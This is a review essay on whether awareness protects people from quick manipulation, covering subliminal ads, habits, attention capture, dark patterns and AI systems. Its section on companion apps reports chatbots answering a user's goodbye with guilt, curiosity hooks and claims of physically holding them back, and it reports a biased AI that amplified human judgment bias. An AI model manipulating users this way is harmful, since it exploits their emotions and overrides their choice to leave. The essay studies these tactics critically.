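The two people split between the intended numbers about 3% more often than with the digits from the first round. When they split, each person read the number intended for them about 12% more often. There was no time limit, but most answers in the online experiment took between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds. The digits were ambiguous, so neither reading was a mistake, and Wei and colleagues did not test whether a warning would have changed anyone's answer. Still, a few hundred quick responses were enough to make the influence somewhat more personal, and many apps collect that many from each user.

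Stronger effects may be possible. Wei and colleagues cite work in which small image changes, produced by networks that had been made harder to fool, substantially disrupted what people saw. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) used nearly invisible image changes to raise the activity of chosen neurons in macaques, with much smaller effects on neighboring ones. They recorded neurons but not choices, so it is unclear what the monkeys perceived.

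### Judgments that drift toward a biased AI

An AI can also shift quick judgments without anyone designing it to do so. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot trained the biased AI in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* on the answers of participants who had called 53% of the arrays of faces sad, when the correct figure was 50%. The AI exaggerated this slight bias and called 65% of them sad.

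The people who then worked with this network saw each array for half a second. Before the interaction, they called 49.9% of arrays sad. During it, they called an average of 56.3% sad in their first answers, rising from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer for the same faces, so they were not just copying it but had learned its bias. The shift developed over hundreds of these quick judgments.

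Participants followed an AI more readily when they were truthfully told it was an AI, presumably because they expected an AI to be good at the task. They changed their answers in about a third of disagreements, while other participants did so in only 16.8% when the researchers presented the same AI as a person. The label had a similar effect when the answers came from a human. People changed their answers in 31.8% of disagreements when they believed the human was an AI, and in 11.3% when they knew it was a human. The label's effect on the drift in participants' own first answers grew over time, but the overall difference was not significant.

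In another experiment, 120 people watched moving dots for one second and estimated what share went to the right. They worked with three algorithms in turn: an accurate one, a biased one that overestimated by about 25 percentage points, and one with random errors. Working with the biased algorithm raised their own estimates, increasing the average error from 0.6 points to 2.7. By the researchers' measures, it influenced them as much as the accurate algorithm did. Yet participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more (d = 0.57), and they rated the biased one's influence about the same as the random one's.

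People therefore underestimated the influence that harmed them. Glickman and Sharot also write that being unaware made participants more susceptible. To establish that, researchers would have to tell some participants about the bias and see whether they drifted less. People may have rated an algorithm's influence by how much they trusted it, and might have drifted just as far even with a better idea of its effect.

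The pattern extends to social judgments. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, produced White men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After seeing such pictures, participants more often picked a White man from a row of six faces as the person most likely to be a financial manager. Participants who saw abstract patterns did not show this change.

### A warning about subliminal advertising

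*Warning* (Verwijmeren, Karremans and colleagues, 2013) reported an experiment in which a warning reduced the effect of brand names that appeared too briefly for people to see. *Given a warning, we can shield ourselves from subliminal messages* (Jarrett, 2013) describes the method. The researchers flashed the name of a soft drink, 7-Up or Nestea, for 17 milliseconds and then asked participants which of the two drinks they would choose. The first study had 173 students, including a control group who were shown no brand. The researchers told half of the other students beforehand that they would receive a subliminal message and that such messages can affect behavior. Thirsty students tended to choose the drink whose name had been flashed, unless they had received the warning.

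The warned students could not know which drink to guard against, so they may have succeeded by distrusting whichever drink came to mind first. Verwijmeren and colleagues similarly propose that the warning made people more cautious about relying on thoughts that come easily. A second study supports this explanation. A warning after the flashes worked as well as one before them, so it must have affected the choice rather than what people took in.

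Holding a long number in memory did not weaken the protection, so it might need little deliberation, which would support the hope that people can resist quickly. However, the first study divided its students by brand exposure, warning and memory load, and the effect appeared only in those who were thirsty. The groups being compared were therefore small, and finding no difference between them is weak evidence that memory load doesn't matter.

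Research on subliminal influence has a poor record, so the flashed names may also have had no real effect for the warning to prevent. The choice of drink was hypothetical, and Jarrett notes that the researchers acknowledged the link between the warning and the choice was obvious. A replication would first have to show that the flashed names influence people who have not been warned.

### Choices prompted by a glance

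Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze*, tried to influence moral judgments only by timing when people were asked to decide. Participants heard a statement such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable" and then saw two possible answers, while a camera tracked their eyes. The computer had secretly picked one answer as the target. It asked for a decision once the participant had looked at the target for at least 750 milliseconds and at the other answer for at least 250 milliseconds. If that didn't happen within three seconds, it asked anyway. The aim was to prompt the decision while the participant was leaning toward the target.

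Twenty participants chose the target 58.2% of the time. A second group of 21 could also answer early, and in the trials that ran until the prompt, they chose the target 55.4% of the time. In interviews after the first experiment, participants showed no awareness that their gaze had affected the timing.

Newell and Le Pelley challenged this result in 2018. The main analysis by Pärnamets and colleagues had left out trials that reached the three-second limit. Someone who already prefers the other answer may barely look at the target, so their trial times out and is excluded. The remaining trials then overrepresent people who preferred the target from the start. When Newell and Le Pelley repeated the experiment and included the time-outs, the effect on moral judgments disappeared, although the method did influence some perceptual judgments. Pärnamets and colleagues, however, had reported that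 their effect remained when they included the time-outs.

Falandays and Spivey (2020), in *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements*, tried again with 56 students and with moral questions on which similar students had split almost evenly. Participants chose the target in 62.7% of the trials that did not time out. But 24% of the moral trials timed out, and in those they chose it only 20.2% of the time. Across all trials, the figure was 52.3%, which was significantly above 50% in a simple test but not in one that allowed for differences between people and between questions (p = 0.087).

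Falandays and Spivey regard this as support for the original finding and suspect their sample was too small for the stricter test. The effect may exist, but if so, it is probably a couple of percentage points, not eight. None of their participants noticed the trick either. That would be alarming if the trick clearly worked, but it isn't evidence that the trick influenced them.

### What a test of awareness would need

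With a few added groups, researchers could use most of these methods to test whether awareness helps. Some participants would face the optimized influence and others a neutral version, such as randomly placed rewards, and half of each group would receive a warning. Comparing warned and unwarned people in the neutral version would show whether a warning makes people correct for a bias that isn't there. The analysis should include every trial, even those where people answer too late.

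Researchers should also vary the content of the warning. In the task with the two squares, they could tell one group that a computer is steering them toward one square, a second group that it places rewards behind the square they are about to ignore, and a third group which square it favors. Asking participants afterwards which square it favored would show whether those who recognized the influence also resisted it. A fixed deadline would show whether the warning still helps when people have to answer quickly, or works only by slowing them down.

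The influence must also be strong enough for researchers to detect a reduction. If a warning halved the influence of the faintest image changes (d = 0.2), the warned and unwarned groups would differ by only 0.1, and researchers would need about 1,570 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The drift in judgments of faces was much larger (d = 0.84), so about 90 people per group would be enough to detect a halving. It would therefore be more practical to study that drift first.

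A good test would also include an accurate AI. In the moving-dots experiment, interacting with the accurate algorithm reduced participants' average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. A warning that led people to ignore every algorithm would protect them from the biased one but also prevent this improvement.

Finally, a convincing test would retrain the manipulating network on records of warned people. A network trained only on unwarned people may do badly against warned ones simply because its model of them is out of date, just as the network trained for humans did badly against a simple algorithm. The warning would then seem to work, but perhaps only until someone retrained the network.

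## Attention capture and habit

A reward can influence people after it has stopped, though in Dezfouli and colleagues' two-square task, the network had to keep supplying wins to hold people's interest in its target. A color that once accompanied rewards can still draw attention when it no longer brings any, and people can keep doing something they have repeated often enough, even after they stop wanting the result. Phone use involves a lot of repetition. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, a study of social media use, cite estimates that Americans check their smartphones 50 to 80 times a day.

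### Colors that used to pay

In *Value-driven attentional capture*, Anderson, Laurent and Yantis (2011) paid people small sums for finding circles of certain colors. Later, the same people had to find the one odd shape in a display, such as a diamond among circles. Color no longer mattered, and finding the shape earned no money. They were still slower when one of the other shapes had a color that used to pay, even though that shape did not otherwise stand out. The delays in such experiments are a small fraction of a second.

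Colors that signal a reward can later capture people's attention even if they did nothing to earn it. In *Pavlovian reward learning underlies value driven attentional capture*, Bucker and Theeuwes (2016) gave participants a task in which certain colors were irrelevant. These colors signaled high or low rewards, which participants received whatever they did. The colors that had signaled high rewards later distracted them more than those that had signaled low rewards.

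*Reward and attentional control in visual search* reports stronger attention capture in people who are impulsive or have less working memory capacity. Deliberation relies on working memory, so the people most prone to capture may also find it hardest to correct for it by thinking.

Participants in the odd-shape task knew what they were looking for and had no reason to look at colors. But when the display first appeared, their attention moved before they could decide where to direct it. Anderson and colleagues did not compare people who had learned about the effect beforehand with people who had not, so their experiment does not show whether a specific warning would help. Experiments in which researchers tell people what to ignore come closer to testing this.

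### Instructions to ignore something

In 2012 Moher and Egeth told people the color of the distractors before a visual search. People did worse than when they weren't told, according to Berggren and Eimer (2021). Moher and Egeth proposed that people first looked at the distractors, much as someone trying not to think of a white bear will think of one. By contrast, people can use the target's color as soon as they learn it.

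Practice reduces the slowdown caused by telling people what to ignore. *Can enhancement and suppression concurrently guide attention?* describes an experiment in which the words "Ignore Red" slowed people's searches during the first 72 trials but made less difference later. It also describes a study in which such cues sped up the search, so the initial slowdown does not appear in every experiment.

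Ignoring something on instruction may be difficult partly because people first have to work out what to attend to instead. In an experiment summarized in *Scottish Vision Group Meeting, Isle of Skye, Scotland, 5–7 April 2019* (2019), a collection of conference abstracts, participants watched overlapping clouds of red and blue dots and tried to spot brief movements in one of them. A voice told them either to attend to one color or to ignore the other. The two instructions carried the same information, but after "ignore" participants spotted fewer movements, and their performance took about 560 milliseconds longer to settle. The researchers think that people turned "ignore blue" into "attend red" before acting on it. That delay is longer than the influence itself, which takes half a second or less. A warning might therefore work faster if it named what to look at rather than what to avoid,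 although the experiment did not involve any attempt to manipulate participants.

People seem to learn to ignore a place more easily than a color. *Unpredictable singleton distractors in visual search can be subject to second-order suppression* reports strong evidence that people can learn to ignore places, but inconsistent evidence for features such as color. In an experiment with 230 people, *Learning alters salience and proactive attentional priority* found that things looked dimmer to participants in places they had learned to ignore. The learning apparently changed what they saw, so they no longer had to resist a distraction each time. *From Capture to Control* (2026) proposes that an initial distraction strengthens this learning. If so, a person may have to give in to an influence a few times before practice protects them.

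Telling people which place to ignore can also work only in part. *Statistical regularities cause attentional suppression with target-matching distractors* describes a study by Burnham in which an arrow showed participants where the target would not appear. They managed to ignore that place in general, but an object there that looked like the target still caught their attention. Such lookalikes caught attention less in a study by Ruthruff and Gaspelin, where the places to ignore stayed the same throughout.

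Other results suggest that people can be more flexible. In *Top-down suppression of negative features applies flexibly contingent on visual search goals*, participants looked for a target defined on each trial as either "not blue" or "not red". When the rule was "not blue", they responded more slowly to targets in a spot where something blue had just appeared, which suggests they were suppressing blue. They did not clearly do this when the rule was "not red", and they could switch from one trial to the next. So people can suppress a color on purpose, at least when the task is to avoid it.

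The red notification badge may be harder to ignore than the distractors in these experiments, even though its fixed color and position should make it easy to learn to ignore. The distractors were never worth looking at, whereas a badge sometimes means a message from a friend. Each such message pairs the badge with a reward again, so years of notifications may strengthen the capture instead of weakening it. Feeds are probably harder still to ignore, because posts people enjoy appear in the same place and format as posts they would rather skip. These are inferences from simple displays, in which a distraction slowed people by a fraction of a second. Someone who glances at a phone loses much more time if they then pick it up and open an app, and that step often depends on habit.

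### Popcorn that nobody liked

Habits form when people repeat an action in the same setting. *Do habits always override intentions?* explains that each repetition strengthens the mental link between the setting and the action and makes alternatives harder to bring to mind, until the setting alone triggers an impulse to act. People usually start for a reason, such as hunger or boredom, but a strong habit depends much less on that reason. *The Pull of the Past* (Neal, Wood and colleagues, 2011) cites experiments in which animals with long training kept pressing a lever for food even when they were full or had come to associate the food with a toxin.

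Neal and colleagues looked for the same pattern by giving 98 people at a campus cinema a box of popcorn each, either an hour or a week old, to eat during 15 minutes of film trailers. People who rarely ate popcorn at the cinema ate less of the stale kind, by about 30 percentage points of the box. For people with strong popcorn habits, the difference was only about 10 points and could have been due to chance. Another 60 people watched music videos in a meeting room, where those with strong habits ate 23 points less when the popcorn was stale.

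Neal and colleagues report that habitual popcorn eaters in a cinema ate about 63% of the box whether it was fresh or stale, although they rated the stale popcorn as low as everyone else did. The claim that staleness made no difference to how much they ate is too strong. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 23 percentage points less stale popcorn to 4 points more, so they may well have cut back somewhat. Better evidence comes from a test of whether habit and setting together changed the effect of staleness, but that result was only just significant (p = 0.043).

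In a second experiment, 89 people in the cinema ate from a box with a handle that forced them to use a particular hand. People with strong habits ate at least as much stale popcorn as fresh when using their usual hand, but about 13 points less of the stale kind when using the other hand, a difference just short of significance. The effect of staleness depended significantly on the combination of habit and hand (p = 0.029). Using the other hand did not make people like the popcorn less, and it did not seem to make them pay less attention to the trailers. Neal and colleagues suggest that it stopped them from eating automatically, so they could act on their dislike of the stale popcorn.

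Nobody told the participants that habit might influence how much they ate, so the experiments did not test that kind of awareness. But the habitual eaters knew that the popcorn was bad and had no apparent reason to want more of it. They seem to have lacked control as they reached into the box, and using the other hand restored some of it. Each reach takes about a second, and during a film people hardly think about the next one. A pause before an app opens could interrupt a habit in the same way, and planning a different response to the same cue might replace it.

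### When intentions change but behavior does not

Warnings mostly try to change what people intend to do. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing intentions. Intentions rose by d = 0.66 and behavior changed by d = 0.36, which means the average participant moved to about the 75th percentile of the comparison group in intention but only to the 64th in behavior. The experiments covered many kinds of behavior and often gave people plenty of time, so the gap does not measure fast influence. But it suggests that researchers who ask warned users only what they plan to do will overestimate the benefit of the warning.

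The gap seems to be wider for habits. According to *Habit Discontinuity, Self-Activation, and the Diminishing Influence of Context Change*, intentions predict behavior less well when people act in stable settings. The paper also cites experiments in which people with strong travel habits, such as always taking the car, asked for less information before choosing how to travel, even when the circumstances were unfamiliar. A habit may therefore keep people from reading a notice as well as from acting on it.

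Some of the evidence that habits override intentions may be misleading. *How we are misinterpreting physical activity intention* points out that studies of exercise include hardly anyone with a strong habit and a weak intention, and that almost nobody exercises without meaning to. If intention seems to matter less when habits are strong, that could be a by-product of the statistical model. The popcorn experiments avoid this problem because the researchers gave unpleasant popcorn to people chosen at random. Unintended behavior is also more plausible with phones than with exercise, because opening an app takes one tap while exercise takes effort from start to finish. Still, the objection is a good reason to look for experiments on phone use itself.

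### People who know they scroll too much

Allcott and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. Participants installed an app that recorded how long they used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They filled in four surveys, three weeks apart, and kept the app for another six weeks. The researchers randomly offered some of them a bonus of $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Independently, they let some participants set daily time limits for each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and in most cases people could not override the limit on the spot.

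The bonus reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments ended, people who had received it still used the apps 19 minutes less per day for three weeks, then 12 minutes less for the next three. We would expect this persistence if social media use is partly a habit.

Participants understood this about themselves, and their predictions of how much they would use the apps after the bonus closely matched their actual use. But they barely acted on it. They learned about the bonus three weeks before it started, so anyone who took habit into account should have cut back early to make the paid weeks easier. The actual reduction was only 12% of what the researchers' model predicts for people who fully account for habit, and it may have been zero. Allcott and colleagues conclude that people can be aware of a habit and still behave as if they were not thinking about it.

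Participants also predicted their overall use quite well. After the researchers reminded them of their recent use, those who received neither treatment underestimated their use by 6.1 minutes a day, or about 4%. The option to set limits reduced use by much more, 22 minutes a day, so ignorance of how much they scroll is unlikely to be the main cause of the excess. The reminders do not seem to have reduced the excess either, because use stayed fairly steady, but there was no group without reminders for comparison.

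Awareness did help people choose a tool that worked. Of the participants who could set limits on their use, 78% set ones that restricted them, without being paid to, and they kept using them until the end. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 for three weeks of access to the feature. They knew which way they wanted to change and roughly by how much, but could not manage it while the app was in front of them, so they set their limits the day before. The surveys had guided them in setting limits that matched their ideal use, and Allcott and colleagues expect that offering the feature alone would have achieved less.

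The researchers also estimated from the experiment that 31% of the use of these apps is caused by self-control problems, defined as using them more than one would have chosen in advance. They assumed that the limits had removed these problems completely, with an immediate reduction of 22 minutes a day. Using an app less today also weakens the desire to use it tomorrow, and accounting for this in their model brought the long-run reduction to 48 minutes a day. A policy brief from June 2026, also titled *Digital addiction*, rounds the 31% to about a third.

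The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, such as how quickly a habit fades, although most of the alternatives the researchers tried gave a larger effect. The participants had responded to advertisements on Facebook and Instagram and were not typical of American adults. The coronavirus pandemic had also just begun. The figure is a share of the time people spend, so it does not mean that 31% of users are addicted.

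### When people call it addiction

Many social media users may believe they are addicted when they only have a habit. *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (Nature Asia, 2025) describes a survey of 380 American Instagram users by Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood. Of these users, 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, but only 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction, such as cravings or withdrawal. The researchers suspect that the news media contribute to this impression. They found 4,383 American news articles from a three-year period that mentioned "social media addiction" and only 50 that mentioned "social media habit".

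*Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025) describes an experiment that tested the effect of the addiction label on 824 users. Half of them first reflected on their own addiction to Instagram. They then reported less control over their use than the others, and they blamed both themselves and the platform more. Wanting to change depends partly on believing that one can, so a notice that calls an app addictive might make users more aware of a problem but less inclined to do anything about it. The coverage of the study mentions feelings of control and blame but not changes in use, so it is unclear whether the label leads people to scroll more.

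The contrast between 18% and 2% depends partly on the criteria researchers use for addiction. Psychologist Esther Rincón told Science Media Centre Spain that the main diagnostic manuals do not list social media addiction, but that clinicians see some very serious cases, particularly among children. Natalia Martín-María, another psychologist the centre asked for comment, pointed out that participants averaged 44 years old, while younger people use these platforms most.

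This study does not contradict Allcott and colleagues, who use "addiction" in the economists' sense of habit combined with poor self-control. Someone can lose 48 minutes a day to addiction in that sense without craving or withdrawal. For such a person, changing the cues may help more than a label. Science Media Centre Spain lists some of the study's suggestions, including turning off notifications, keeping the phone out of sight and switching the screen to grayscale. Grayscale would remove the colors that may have come to signal a reward.

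### Chatbots that answer a goodbye

Companion apps let people chat with an AI character that acts as a friend or partner. Users often say goodbye before leaving, which gives the app a chance to stop them. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found a goodbye in 23% of conversations with the chatbot Cleverbot and about 12% of those in two other datasets, but in more than half of the longest conversations.

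De Freitas and colleagues tested six popular apps, using the language model GPT-4o to play the user. After four exchanges, the simulated user said goodbye, and the researchers classified the app's reply. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of 1,000 replies were emotionally manipulative, with rates ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, the chatbot hinted at something the user would miss, sounded hurt, or described itself as physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, produced no manipulative replies in 200 attempts.

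The researchers then tested five of these tactics on 1,161 people. Each person chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a plain farewell or a manipulative reply. They could then end the conversation immediately with a button or stay for up to ten more minutes. After a plain farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. The most effective reply, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing," kept them for 98 seconds and led them to send 3.6 messages. The other four tactics kept them for 42 to 63 seconds.

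These differences probably overstate the power of manipulation, because every manipulative reply invited a response and the plain farewell did not. An ordinary friendly question might also have kept people talking, but no group received one. The researchers had also told participants when to say goodbye, so some may not have wanted to leave. Even so, in a further experiment with 1,160 people, the appeal to curiosity worked as well after 5 minutes of chat as after 15, so it did not need a long relationship. Those who received it did not expect to enjoy continuing any more than the others did, but they were more curious about what the chatbot would say.

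Many people who kept chatting were still trying to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply, and in about three quarters of them the person repeated that they were going. Some had clearly noticed the pressure, such as one who asked "Are you threatening me?". Others were polite, and one offered to come back that evening after the chatbot claimed to grab them by the arm. The researchers counted a protest or a second goodbye as staying longer, so part of the extra time reflects people resisting or saying goodbye politely.

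The experiments do not show whether people who recognized the manipulation left sooner. The conversations the researchers read excluded everyone who left without replying, and the manipulation ratings came from a separate group of 1,137 people, who read a short exchange and imagined being the user. They rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a plain farewell, so people can recognize such messages as manipulative when they read them calmly. They also rated how inclined they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 74 when the chatbot claimed to hold the user back, 46 after a plain farewell, and 43 when the chatbot promised one more thing to say.

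Unlike the people distracted by a rewarded color, these users could easily act on a decision to resist, since ending the conversation took two clicks. Those who stayed out of curiosity may not have wanted to resist at that moment, while many of the others seem to have felt that leaving without answering would be rude. Telling users that the chatbot is trying to keep them would not satisfy their curiosity, but it might help the polite ones if it convinced them that they don't have to explain themselves to a chatbot.

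## Manipulative interface design: recognizing it and resisting it

Companion apps use well-chosen sentences to keep people from leaving, but a website can steer people with just a button. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" for an interface that steers people toward choices against their own interests. Some work through speed or inertia. A preselected box adds travel insurance to an order unless the buyer notices and unticks it. A bright "accept" button beside a grey "reject" button catches the eye first. A countdown next to a price, or a note that only two rooms are left, hurries people into buying before comparing offers.

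People deal with many of these designs within seconds. According to *Data Sharing and Website Competition* (2024), a set of slides by the economists Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, people took an average of 5.72 seconds to respond to a cookie banner in a survey and 7.55 seconds in their ordinary browsing. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2025) used a computer vision model to measure which parts of a banner stand out (*Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR*). They found that 38% of the banners that complied with European privacy law still drew attention to the button that permits data sharing.

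### What the designs do to behavior

*Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) reports the best-known evidence, from two large experiments with American adults. In the first, participants answered questions about privacy, and the researchers then told them they had been signed up for an identity-theft protection service that would cost money after a free trial. Participants believed the offer was real. In a control group that could simply accept or decline, 11.3% accepted.

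Another group saw a mild dark pattern, with a preselected button labelled "Accept and continue (recommended)" and an alternative labelled only "Other options". Anyone who chose the alternative had to confirm that they did not want to protect their data. In this group, 25.8% accepted. A third group saw an aggressive version, which also made people who declined sit through screens of information and answer a confusingly worded question. In that group, 41.9% accepted, 3.7 times the rate in the control group. The aggressive version probably got much of its extra effect by wearing people down, so the mild version is the better example of fast influence.

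Less educated participants were more susceptible than others to the mild design. The aggressive design angered people, but the mild one caused no similar backlash, which suggests that many of the people it influenced did not feel manipulated. A company might therefore prefer the mild version even though it gets fewer sign-ups. The price of the service had little effect on how many people accepted it.

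The second experiment compared individual tactics. Hiding information, asking trick questions and making it tedious to decline were particularly effective, while messages urging people to act immediately did not increase acceptance. However, *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Koh and Seah in which countdown timers and low-stock messages increased purchases, especially among older consumers. Perhaps urgency works better on people shopping for something they want than on people receiving an offer they never asked for.

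Newer experiments confirm that dark patterns can change behavior even when people have a reason to be careful. For *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?* (2025), Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues built a realistic imitation video-streaming site. According to University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, more than 1,700 people made six privacy choices while signing up. Half were told to choose as they normally would, and the other half to protect their privacy as much as possible. Preselected options, less visible ways to refuse, extra clicks and repeated requests led people in both groups to give up more data.

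Having a privacy goal gave participants "some protection", according to University of Chicago Computer Science's *Designed to Deceive*. The article concludes that growing awareness of dark patterns is not enough to protect consumers. The experiment did not quite test this, because its instructions did not tell participants that the site would try to manipulate them, or how. The experiment shows that motivation alone is insufficient, but not how much a warning about the tactics would have helped.

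Obstacles to refusing seem to influence people more than purely visual tricks do. In *Designing Consent* (2025), Farronato, Fradkin and Lin varied the cookie banners people saw while browsing. They found that deliberately making it harder to refuse had the strongest influence, while changes in appearance alone had less. Even with a neutral banner, people accepted all cookies in 55% of their choices during ordinary browsing, so a high acceptance rate alone is not proof that a design manipulated anyone.

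In the first experiment in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2021), most of the 228 participants agreed to every request whether or not the banner contained a dark pattern, which left little room for the designs to increase acceptance. The researchers then reversed the designs to favor privacy, and more people refused when refusal was preselected or accepting took more effort. Graßl and colleagues add that years of banners without a real choice may have taught people to click "accept" out of habit, and that participants may trust researchers with their data more than they would trust a website.

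### Spotting the design

*From Awareness to Action* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2020 study by Linda Di Geronimo and colleagues that found at least one dark pattern in 95% of 240 popular mobile apps. The study also showed people examples of apps in use and asked whether they noticed anything manipulative. Most did not, a failure the researchers called "dark pattern-blindness". People became better at spotting the designs once they knew that some might be present, but the experiment did not measure whether they also made better choices.

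In *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it*, Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues (2021) surveyed 406 people in the United Kingdom. Participants viewed ten redesigned screens from real services, nine of which contained dark patterns, for 10 to 40 seconds each. After each screen disappeared, they described any element that might influence them and explained its purpose. At the end, the researchers explained the designs and asked participants how likely each design was to influence them.

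Participants did fairly well, with 59% identifying the dark patterns on at least five of the nine screens. But they knew they were looking for manipulation, and people rarely look for it when they book a hotel. Their success also varied greatly between designs. In the table, expected influence runs from −2 (strongly disagreeing that the design would be likely to influence them) to 2 (strongly agreeing).

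| Design | Fully recognized | Expected influence |
|---|---|---|
| Message that hotel rooms are selling out | 84% | 0.39 |
| Refusal worded to shame the user | 71% | −0.85 |
| Next episode starts automatically | 49% | 0.72 |
| Preselected option with confusing wording | 40% | −0.14 |
| Several consents bundled into one button | 14% | 0.36 |

Almost everyone noticed the message about hotel rooms, but on average they still thought it was somewhat likely to influence them. One participant called it "ridiculous" to be manipulated by booking and streaming sites while knowing about it. Most people also recognized the shaming message, but they expected to ignore it. Rossi and Bongard-Blanchy (2021) argue in *All in one stroke?* that different designs therefore need different remedies. Better recognition could help with designs people overlook, while designs people recognize but cannot resist need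 other kinds of support.

People who spotted more of the designs expected to be influenced somewhat less. Someone who recognized all nine would rate their likelihood of being influenced by each design an estimated 0.6 points or so lower than someone who recognized none. General awareness, measured by agreement that websites can influence one's own choices, did not predict lower expected influence, and people who strongly agreed expected to be influenced more.

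Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues conclude that awareness does not enable people to resist. Their survey cannot establish this because it measured predictions rather than behavior. Someone who says that websites influence them will naturally expect particular websites to do so, which would hide any benefit from knowing about the problem. People who are good at spotting tricks may also overestimate their immunity, much as most people in the anchoring experiments believed that an irrelevant number had not affected them. Participants in the survey were more worried about manipulative design affecting other people than themselves.

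The results for education show why the difference between prediction and behavior matters. In the survey, people with no more than a high school education recognized fewer designs than those with a bachelor's degree or vocational training, but did not expect to be influenced more. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment, however, less educated people were more susceptible to the mild design.

### Refusing without reading

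To observe behavior directly, Guo and colleagues wrote software that inserted dark patterns into 55 real websites, then asked 29 people to complete 10 to 20 shopping tasks each. The researchers did not mention dark patterns beforehand, and 25 participants believed the inserted designs came from the websites themselves.

Participants avoided the highlighted button every time it appeared and the shaming messages 85% of the time. They avoided confusing wording only 47% of the time, preselected options 44% of the time, and hidden information, such as an extra fee that appeared after a click, 18% of the time.

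In interviews afterwards, several participants said they dismissed pop-ups without reading them. One described closing them as an "automatic instinct, even if it's good for me". Another felt moral pressure from the shaming messages but was used to refusing. Research on quick but correct intuitions gives some reason to hope for fast defenses like these. People seem to have learned through practice to refuse without needing to think about it.

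However, a reflex to get a screen out of the way offers no protection when the quickest way forward is to accept. Someone who hurries past a preselected insurance plan, for example, has bought it. The habit could therefore make people more vulnerable to defaults, even though it protects them from pop-ups, which they refuse by closing. It can also make them miss useful offers, as the participant who closed everything acknowledged.

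These avoidance rates do not measure resistance, because Guo and colleagues describe no comparison group that saw neutral versions of the screens. Perhaps nobody clicked the highlighted button because nobody wanted the subscription it offered. The shop was also simulated, so participants had less reason than usual to care about an extra charge. They were young, well-educated people who shopped online at least weekly, and older or less experienced shoppers might not have learned the same defenses.

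Haste may not be the only reason people miss preselected options. Guo and colleagues gave the tasks to five web-browsing AI agents built on models available in 2025. The agents avoided 62% to 68% of the dark patterns overall, compared with 67.5% for people, and did worst on the same three types. These designs may therefore be hard to handle even for a system that does not get tired or impatient.

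### Defaults that announce their purpose

Most of these studies leave unclear how much people knew about an influence while it was acting on them. Experiments with transparent defaults deal with this better because researchers tell some people that the default is there to steer them. The options stay the same and people can easily switch, so if those who were told still follow the default, it isn't because they had no alternative.

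The philosopher Luc Bovens argued in 2009 that nudges, which steer people without removing options or changing prices much, typically "work best in the dark". Students may be less willing to pick the salad if they know that the cafeteria put it first to improve their diet. Employees may be less inclined to join a savings plan if they understand the bias it relies on. Governments might therefore have to choose between being open about a nudge and making it work. Bovens wanted a watchful person to be able to detect each nudge, and did not think it enough for a government to announce that it uses nudges in general.

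George Loewenstein and colleagues tested the claim in 2015 with a hypothetical advance directive, a document in which people state what medical care they would want if they became too ill to say. The form's default favored prolonging life for some participants and comfort for others. Some participants learned about the default before choosing, while others learned about it afterwards and could then revise their choices. The default still influenced choices in both groups.

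In 2018, Hendrik Bruns and colleagues published a laboratory experiment in which people could contribute real money to reducing carbon emissions. People contributed more when an amount was preset. Some participants read that the preset amount might influence their decision, others read its purpose, and a third group read both. None of these disclosures significantly reduced the preset amount's effect.

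Later studies suggest something similar. Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Ruth Pogacar reported in 2016 that people kept following defaults after learning how they were meant to work. In 2019 Yavor Paunov, Michaela Wänke and Tobias Vogel found that such disclosure could even make a default more effective, possibly because people saw its source as more sincere. Floor Kroese and colleagues tested a setup like Bovens's cafeteria in snack shops at a Dutch railway station. Moving healthier food to the checkout increased its sales, with or without a sign explaining the placement. With only three shops, this field experiment cannot rule out a moderate effect of the sign.

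The evidence therefore suggests that defaults don't need secrecy to work. Disclosure may still make some difference, because a study can miss a modest reduction in their effect. Such a reduction would fit Bovens's claim, which was only that nudges work best when people are unaware of them. Defaults may also withstand disclosure unusually well. A trick question, for instance, depends on misunderstanding, so explaining what it means should remove most of its effect.

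These results also do not carry over directly to preselected boxes on shopping sites. Participants could already see the preset amount, so they learned only about the intention or tactic behind it from the disclosures, whereas a shopper may not have noticed the box at all. The defaults in these experiments also had respectable aims, such as protecting the climate or improving people's diets. People might react differently to learning that a company preselected a subscription because it profits when they forget to cancel.

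### Why people keep a default they know about

One reason is inertia. Changing a default takes effort, even if only a click and a moment's thought, and telling people about the default does not reduce that effort. The experiments by Graßl and colleagues fit this explanation, because preselecting the refusal moved people toward privacy, just as websites use preselection to move them away from it. If inertia is the main cause, preselecting nothing and requiring everyone to choose should remove most of the effect.

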